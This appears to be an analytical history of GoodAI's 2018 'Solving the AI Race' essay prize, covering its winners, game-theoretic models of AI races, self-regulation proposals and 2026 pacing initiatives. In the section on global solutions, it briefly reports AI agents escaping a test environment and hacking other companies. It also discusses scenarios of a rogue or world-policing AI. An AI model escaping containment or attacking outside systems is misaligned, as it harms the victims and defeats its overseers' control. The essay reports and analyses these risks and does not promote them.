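| Form of AGI | A single agent | A set of narrow components, or something broader than either |

This list is more useful than the C1 roadmap in one way, because its premises are explicit and people can check them as evidence arrives.

The guess of 15 years pointed to about 2032, but a widely recognised race arrived at least six years earlier. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance became popular among US policymakers, according to Transformer. By June 2026, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

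People still dispute whether the winner will take all. Some of President Trump's advisers define winning as getting the world to use American technology, which is a contest with no definite end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage is a key open question. It adds that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The workshop's guess combined the existence of a decisive advantage with the race to get it, but people can race for such an advantage without knowing whether it exists.

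The assumption about large projects has held up well. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the enormous computing needs of the latest models as one reason so few organisations can steer AI development. The US government has also tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips. This supports the counter-assumption that talent is not the only constraint.

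The three paths have fared worse, because they tied the form of AI to the form of the race. Participants expected a general system to produce a single winner and a modular one to keep power balanced. In 2026 several companies compete with general-purpose models, so a general system does not by itself produce a monopoly. In the *Intelligence Rising* games, too, several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which the facilitators called "winners take all rather than winner takes all". None of the workshop's paths covered this outcome. The game's rules partly determine how it ends, so the games are better evidence that the outcome is possible than that it is likely.

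### The prize round

As late as 30 September 2017, Rosa was announcing the prize round for November under the name Race Avoidance. GoodAI then postponed it to 18 January 2018 so that more partners and members of the public could help design it, and renamed it Solving the AI Race. The new name was an odd choice because the workshop had just lowered its aim from avoiding the race to managing it.

The round offered $15,000 and was the first in the General AI Challenge that did not involve programming. In *Launch of “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*, Rosa (2018) invited people from all disciplines to enter. His 17-member advisory board included people from Facebook, Microsoft, Tencent and Nvidia.

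Entrants could propose policies for immediate use, answer questions about the race, suggest better ways of approaching the problem, or submit frameworks and roadmaps. They had to write in English, provide a summary of at most two pages, and let GoodAI publish their work. They could also include a paper of any length.

By the 18 May deadline, 194 people from 41 countries had registered and GoodAI had received 59 submissions, according to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*. That is about 30 submissions for every 100 registrations, compared with fewer than three per 100 in the first round of the Challenge. The difference is unsurprising, because writing an essay is much easier than building a learning agent.

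### How the judges chose

GoodAI's staff read all the submissions and passed an anonymous shortlist to five judges. GoodAI named them as Danit Gal, by then at Keio University in Japan; Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville; Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology; Rodolfo Rosini of Zeroth.ai, which invests in AI start-ups; and Rosa himself. Most of them already had links to the project. Gal had been at the Tokyo workshop, Yampolskiy advised the institute, and he and Dignum sat on the round's advisory board. Anonymity gave some protection against favouritism towards particular entrants, but it could not stop any view of the problem that the judges shared from influencing their choices.

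The judges gave each entry between 0 and 3 points on five criteria:

- Impact: how far it could improve humanity's chances of a good future.
- Feasibility: how practical it would be to carry out.
- Acceptance: how likely the people and organisations involved would be to agree to it.
- Integrity: how ethical it was, including whether it put anyone at a disadvantage.
- Novelty: whether anyone had suggested it before.

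The judges scored the entries separately to avoid influencing each other, then met to count the scores and choose the winners (Rosa, 2018, *Solving the AI Race finalists*).

If all five criteria counted equally, a new and agreeable proposal with no impact could earn 12 of a judge's 15 points. A proven remedy borrowed from another industry would lose points for lack of novelty. Impact and acceptance also tend to conflict, because the easiest agreements to sign are often those that require the least of their members. No criterion directly measured whether a proposal would still work if someone cheated, although broken agreements were one of the two dangers the round was meant to address.

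Afanasjeva and colleagues originally described two prizes in the Prague report, one for the entry that most impressed an expert jury and another for "business acceptance". Industry leaders would judge the jury's ten best entries and could add a few others they found promising. In the actual round, a single panel estimated how acceptable each idea would be. Rosa and Rosini were the only judges from business, and none of the advisers from Facebook, Microsoft, Tencent or Nvidia was on the panel.

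This was a real loss, because whether a proposal can slow a race depends largely on whether the leading developers would adopt it, and under the original plan people in industry would at least have been asked. Executives can praise a proposal without committing to it, but their objections would have been useful to the entrants.

### The winners

Rosa announced the results on 18 July 2018. One of the winners, Gordon Worley, posted the list the next day. Worley (2018), in *Solving the AI Race Finalists*, gives these six entries:

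| Entry | Authors | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| *Solving the Artificial Intelligence Race* | Kesavan Athimoolam | $3,000 |
| *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* | Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger | $3,000 |
| *A Theory of International AI Coordination* | Ehrik L. Aldana | $3,000 |
| *Framework for managing risks related to emergence of AI/AGI* | David Klimek | $2,000 |
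| *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* | Gordon Worley | $2,000 |
| *The AI Engineers' Guild* | Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho | $2,000 |

GoodAI's results page lists David Klimek twice, once correctly as a runner-up and once by mistake among the top entries. The biography under the mistaken listing is that of Turchin's co-author, Denkenberger, an assistant professor of mechanical engineering in Alaska who co-founded an organisation for feeding people after disasters. Klimek was a business consultant with a computer science degree from Charles University in Prague, and he won $2,000.

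GoodAI had wanted a wide range of people, and the winners were varied. Athimoolam was a freelancer trying to build AGI, Aldana was a research fellow at a law school, and Stuttard wrote screenplays and novels. But the Prague report had called for behavioural economists, psychologists, game theorists and security experts, and none of these professions appears in the winners' biographies.

The judges concluded that no entry completely and robustly solved all the problems of an AI race, which was more than anyone could reasonably have expected from a four-month essay competition. Rosa called the round a first stage for collecting diverse ideas, and said the next would probably focus on measurable targets and on testing how robust the proposals were. Focusing on these would have filled the main gap in the judging criteria.

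### The Prague panel and the end of the Challenge

Five of the prize winners discussed their ideas on 24 August 2018 at the Human-Level AI Conference in Prague. The event combined three established conferences and drew more than 500 people, according to GoodAI's *HLAI Conference*. GoodAI, the local host, organised their session, "AI Race and Societal Impacts". The nine other speakers included Ó hÉigeartaigh, two of the judges, and officials from the United Nations and DARPA, the US military's research agency.

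Press coverage focused on an audience member's question about whether a scientist who had built an evil AGI should publish the method. Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?* reports that Hava Siegelmann of DARPA favoured publishing, because others might find good uses for it. The questioner then explained that it could have no good uses. Irakli Beridze of the United Nations and Ó hÉigeartaigh opposed publishing. Turchin thought that only the most trustworthy people should have such a system, and the investor Tak Lo offered, apparently as a joke, to buy it.

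The question ruled out any benefit from the research, which made it too easy to be a test of anyone's view of openness. Most AI research has both good and bad uses, and the Tokyo report had left open how much to publish even about "solutions" to the race. Nonetheless, the answers show that the discussion had moved far from the Prague workshop's general praise of transparency. Rosa (2018), in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, called the winners' appearance on the panel a highlight of the event.

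GoodAI seems never to have held the follow-up round. It lists results for only two rounds of the Challenge, and there is also no sign of the further gradual learning round that Rosa had promised for 2018. The company held another workshop on the race in Berlin in 2018 and published a report on it.

It is unclear what became of the AI Roadmap Institute, and GoodAI does not appear to have announced the institute's closure. Rosa's current biography mentions neither the institute nor the Challenge. It lists his current work as *Space Engineers 2*, characters for games, and autonomous agents, including swarms of drones.

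## What the winning entries proposed

Ehrik Aldana and Gordon Worley both used payoff matrices to explain why competitors race to build AI when they could cooperate. A payoff matrix is a table for two players who each choose between two actions. It lists both players' payoffs for all four combinations of actions, so a reader can work out what each player would do if it expected the other to cooperate or to cheat. Aldana's players are states and Worley's are companies.

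### Aldana's four games

Aldana expected governments to take control of AI development because of its military importance, with the United States and China in the lead. In his theory, two such states can join a coordination regime, an agreement that sets, monitors and enforces AI safety standards. Each state then keeps to the regime or breaks it by developing AI on its own. How a state ranks the four possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), determines which of four well-known games it is playing.

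| Game | Both keep to the regime | Only the rival keeps to it | Only this state keeps to it | Neither keeps to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both states break the regime and end up worse off than if both had kept it. In Deadlock, they also break it, but they prefer open competition to the regime. In Chicken, a state wants to cheat if its rival complies but to comply if its rival cheats, because two uncontrolled programmes would be the worst result. In a Stag Hunt, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the two can cooperate if they trust each other.

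The rankings depend on what the states believe. In Aldana's example of Chicken, each state values a beneficial AI at 10 and a harmful one at −9. Each believes the regime has a 90% chance of producing a beneficial AI and a 10% chance of producing a harmful one, and expects an equal share of the benefit. A state working alone has a 50% chance of producing either.

If both states keep to the regime, each expects a benefit of 4.5 (half of 90% of 10) and a harm of 0.9 (10% of 9), for a payoff of 3.6. A state that cheats keeps its share and adds a programme of its own, with an expected benefit of 5 and an expected harm of 4.5, so its payoff rises to 4.1. The loyal state suffers the extra harm without the extra benefit, so its payoff falls to −0.9. If neither keeps to the regime, each expects a benefit of 5 from its own programme and a harm of 4.5 from each of the two programmes, for a payoff of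 −4.

| | State B keeps to the regime | State B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps to the regime** | A: 3.6, B: 3.6 | A: −0.9, B: 4.1 |
| **State A breaks it** | A: 4.1, B: −0.9 | A: −4, B: −4 |

Aldana's conclusion that a rational state in Chicken should expect to cooperate is too optimistic. With these payoffs, a state does better by cheating whenever it is more than about 86% sure that its rival will stay loyal, so a state's reputation for reliability can encourage its rival to cheat.

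The reward for cheating on a loyal rival is only 0.5, the difference between the benefit and the harm that a state expects from its own programme. It shrinks as the state becomes more afraid of a harmful AI. Keeping all the other numbers in the example fixed gives these results:

| Harm that each state expects from a harmful AI | What the states are playing |
|---|---|
| Less than about 0.56 | Deadlock |
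| About 0.56 to 1.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.25 to 10 | Chicken |
| More than 10 | A game in which each keeps to the regime whatever the other does |

This supports Aldana's advice to persuade the public and political leaders that AI could cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues later found a similar pattern in their model, where states pause if they fear a catastrophe enough. But in Aldana's analysis, moderate fear leaves states in a game of Chicken, where a state can still gain by cheating.

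The table does not include the Stag Hunt, and Aldana's own example of one, with a benefit of 7 and a harm of 17, is not actually a Stag Hunt. If state B cooperates by keeping to the regime, state A gets 0.19 by cooperating and −4.81 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by cheating. Cooperating is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Under Aldana's ranking, though, a state in a Stag Hunt should prefer to cheat if its rival does. He also contradicted this ranking by writing that cooperating is the dominant strategy in a Stag Hunt, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. The difference matters in practice because the states in his example don't need to trust each other, as they would in a real Stag Hunt.

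The problem arises because, in Aldana's formulas, a state that cheats keeps its full share of the regime's benefits. A state will then cooperate with a cooperating rival only if its own programme has negative value, and will cheat when its rival cheats only if that programme is still worth more than the regime. Both conditions can hold only if the regime is expected to do more harm than good, in which case no state would want to join it.

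Expelling cheats would change this. In the Chicken example, a state that cheated on a loyal rival and lost its share of the benefits would get −0.4 instead of 4.1, so it would have no reason to cheat. Aldana recommended spending resources on enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, but judging by his numbers, enforcement would be just as useful in Chicken.

His formulas also omit the fear of coming second. Aldana wrote that the first state to build advanced AI would have a decisive advantage, yet a loyal state in his model gets the same benefit from the regime whether or not its rival cheats. He acknowledged that the theory covers only two states making a single choice, and that even the states would struggle to put numbers on their beliefs. It is much more useful for working out which beliefs matter than for predicting what the United States or China will do.

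### Worley's self-regulatory organisation

Worley proposed that AI developers set up a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a non-governmental body through which an industry sets and enforces rules on its own members. The prize-winning version was an essay written for the round. A later preprint, posted on 2 October 2018, makes the same argument with the same numbers in the form of an academic article.

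In *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, Worley proposes a self-regulatory organization for AGI that could certify developers' safety work, distribute research funding and let safety experts oversee the industry. Worley points to examples of self-regulation in other fields. The American Medical Association sets standards for doctors, the US Green Building Council certifies buildings, and advertisers regulate themselves partly to avoid stricter laws.

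The argument for it starts with two companies that must each spend $1 trillion to develop AGI, for a market worth $4 trillion. If one gets there first, it takes the whole market and makes a profit of $3 trillion, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, they split the market and each make a profit of $1 trillion. The companies could agree to tie and take their time over safety, but either could pretend to agree and race in secret.

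| Profit in trillions of dollars | Company B cooperates | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A cooperates** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −1, B: 3 |
| **Company A races** | A: 3, B: −1 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If B cooperates, A makes $3 trillion by racing and $1 trillion by cooperating. If B races, A makes $1 trillion by racing and loses $1 trillion by cooperating. A does $2 trillion better by racing in both cases, so A would prefer to cooperate only if the penalty for racing were more than $2 trillion.

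This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that the companies make the same $1 trillion each whether both race or both cooperate. Their combined profit is $2 trillion in every cell of the table, so cooperating doesn't increase it. Worley assumes that a racing company neglects safety, and so sets humanity's payoff at minus infinity if either company races and plus infinity if both cooperate.

These companies therefore have little obvious reason to create a body that could fine them $2 trillion. In Worley's examples from other industries, the motive is often the threat of regulation or the need to reassure the public, and AI companies would need similar outside pressure.

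The companies would have their own motive to cooperate if a disaster hurt them too. Suppose a race started by either company costs each of them $3 trillion in expected harm. If its rival cooperated, a company would make $1 trillion by cooperating and nothing by racing. If its rival raced, it would lose $4 trillion by cooperating and $2 trillion by racing. This is a true Stag Hunt, in which inspections could achieve a lot just by showing each company that the other was keeping its word.

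Worley suggests inspections, financial penalties written into contracts, public campaigns against cheats, shared discoveries, and the forced shutdown of any AGI a company builds outside the agreement. Worley accepts that the SRO would need several of these tools at once and that governments might have to enforce some of them. Armies may also join the race, so the SRO might need a partner such as the United Nations.

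Worley also gives reasons not to create a self-regulatory organization (SRO). It could turn into a guild that keeps out qualified researchers, take money and effort away from technical safety work, or reward the wrong behaviour and make AGI less safe. It could also make the problem look closer to solved than it is, which would discourage further research. This last danger seems the most serious, because an SRO that couldn't impose very large penalties could still issue certificates that give the impression of progress.

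A reader of *Avoiding AI Races Through Self-Regulation*, Worley's short online summary of the proposal, raised a more basic problem by asking what would stop one developer from going ahead without oversight if nine out of ten joined a voluntary body. Worley replied that members could share patents and trade secrets, and could act as a cartel to shut outsiders out of the market. Sharing secrets would make membership attractive, but it would also help weaker members catch up, which can make a race more dangerous. The threat of exclusion is less convincing, because a company about to capture a $4 trillion market has little reason to fear its competitors' disapproval.

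The preprint lists ten organisations that could take on the role. Most of them, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, study the dangers of AI or campaign about them. They have expertise but no authority over developers. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded, was a more natural candidate.

### Self-regulation in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to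 experts Nolan cites, the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that could verify a slowdown and bind everyone at the same time. This approach starts with governments, which Worley had seen as possible partners for an SRO.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies wanted help. They might all be safer if they slowed down together, but any company that slowed down alone would risk losing. In this version, unlike in Worley's game, the companies themselves gain from an agreement.

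A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September came closer to Worley's proposal. It called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, negotiating the terms among themselves and letting third parties verify compliance. The letter did not present this as a substitute for government action, but argued that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. Worley had also thought an SRO could move faster than an intergovernmental body.

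The most specific offer from a company was OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on the limits together and have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

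Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own record on perplexity and offering to work on shared measures. But perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool, but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit that a complete scheme would need to make up for.

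Unlike Worley's proposal, OpenAI's includes a number that could show when a company has exceeded the limit. But it has no inspections or penalties, so companies in Worley's original game would still race. If they fear a disaster enough to be in a Stag Hunt, reliable information about each other might be enough to sustain an agreement. But figures that companies calculate themselves, with nobody named to check them, are not reliable enough for that.

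### Turchin and Denkenberger's global solutions

In their entry, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger surveyed ways to protect the whole world from dangerous AI and promised to classify them. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, which they published with Brian Patrick Green in 2019, seems to be a later version of that entry. In the article, a solution is local if it makes one particular AI safe and global if it ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. Even a perfect local solution at one laboratory does not stop another laboratory from building an unsafe AI. The article divides global solutions into four groups.

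The first group of proposals would prevent advanced AI altogether. Governments could ban it, perhaps through a United Nations agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, or restrict something that developers need. The scarcest of these resources was chip factories, and the world had about 200. Turchin and colleagues rejected this approach because the pressure to build AI was too strong and a ban would deprive people of its benefits. They thought a powerful enough agency might win support only after a spectacular accident. Events in 2026 partly fit this view. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, although the statement's signatories wanted the means to slow down, not a ban.

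In the second group, one AI becomes powerful enough to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a limited version called an "AI Nanny", which would watch over the world while people worked out how to build something better. The article's main objection is that an American AI would have to stop Chinese projects, which could be an act of war. A country that learned of such a plan might attack first, even with nuclear weapons. This danger is missing from GoodAI's roadmap, in which C1 keeps a monopoly on AGI and no government reacts.

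The third group relies on many AIs that police each other, much as an immune system stops a single cancerous cell from multiplying. Together they would be more intelligent than any rogue AI, and openness between developers would keep any one developer from getting far ahead. But a rogue AI might release an engineered virus before the others could respond. Turchin and colleagues also accept Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more teams can increase the danger, so creating enough AIs to keep each other in check could make an unsafe one more likely.

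The last group makes humans part of the AI, for example through brain implants or "uploads", which are working copies of human minds on computers. This would leave no separate machine whose goals had to match a person's, but that person's goals might still conflict with everyone else's. Uploads are a long way off, and a more powerful AI that no longer needed people could emerge inside the system.

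The article ends with five local solutions that its authors think could spread most safely across the world. One is Eric Drexler's idea of Comprehensive AI Services, in which people use many specialised superhuman tools instead of a single AI with its own goals. Another is to sell safety as a service, like antivirus software. Developers would have a selfish reason to buy it, because they want their AI to do what they intend, so it could reach companies that refuse to join any alliance. The Prague workshop's anonymous helpline was meant to reach such companies too. The article acknowledges that a buyer could use the service to make an AI serve selfish ends.

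Three of the five solutions depend on some form of AI police, which is a weakness. Turchin and colleagues rule out an AI Nanny partly because the world lacks the coordination to create one, and an AI police force would face much the same obstacle whenever it had to inspect or stop a project in another country. The states would first need the sort of agreement that Aldana was trying to explain.

The article's forecast was better. It described the gradual acceleration of several "self-improving organisations", in which people and AI work together, as the most plausible route to a mild form of superintelligence. By June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. But the article also put Google ahead "by a large margin", which is no longer true.

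### The other three winners

GoodAI described the other three winners' backgrounds in more detail than their ideas. Kesavan Athimoolam's entry was about mitigating the problems of an AI race. He was working on a brain-like AGI that people could inspect, and believed that the deep learning methods of the time would not lead to AGI. That belief looks less plausible in 2026, when the companies leading the race all build their models with deep learning.

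David Klimek offered a framework for managing the risks of AI and AGI as they emerge. It matched Klimek's work as a consultant, which involved analysing complex systems and finding out what the people affected by them needed.

Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed an AI engineers' guild to reduce risk. Stuttard belonged to the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, and GoodAI said that science fiction had inspired the entry. A guild is close to Worley's idea, except that its members would be engineers, not companies. That could be an advantage, because companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers and cannot easily replace them. The 2026 statement shows that employees of rival companies can act together, but signing a statement is much easier than refusing to work on a dangerous project. Worley's objection about keeping out qualified people would also apply to a guild.

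### The special issue

Entrants were also invited to write for a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, edited by Roman Yampolskiy, one of the judges, and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. The articles came out in 2019, and Yampolskiy and Duettmann collected ten of them in a book, *Artificial Superintelligence* (2020). In the preface, they argue that coordination could allow developers to slow down when necessary, and that there was still time to shape relations between developers.

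Turchin and Denkenberger are the only prize winners in the book, which is subtitled *Coordination & Strategy*. It includes neither of the two winning entries that used game theory to study coordination. Worley's preprint is also absent, though it refers to "this special issue", so Worley probably intended it for the journal. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who took part in the Tokyo workshop, contributed an article on how to keep the peace in a society of AIs. The other articles cover subjects such as forecasting transformative AI, the welfare of AI systems and the oversight of teaching software in schools.
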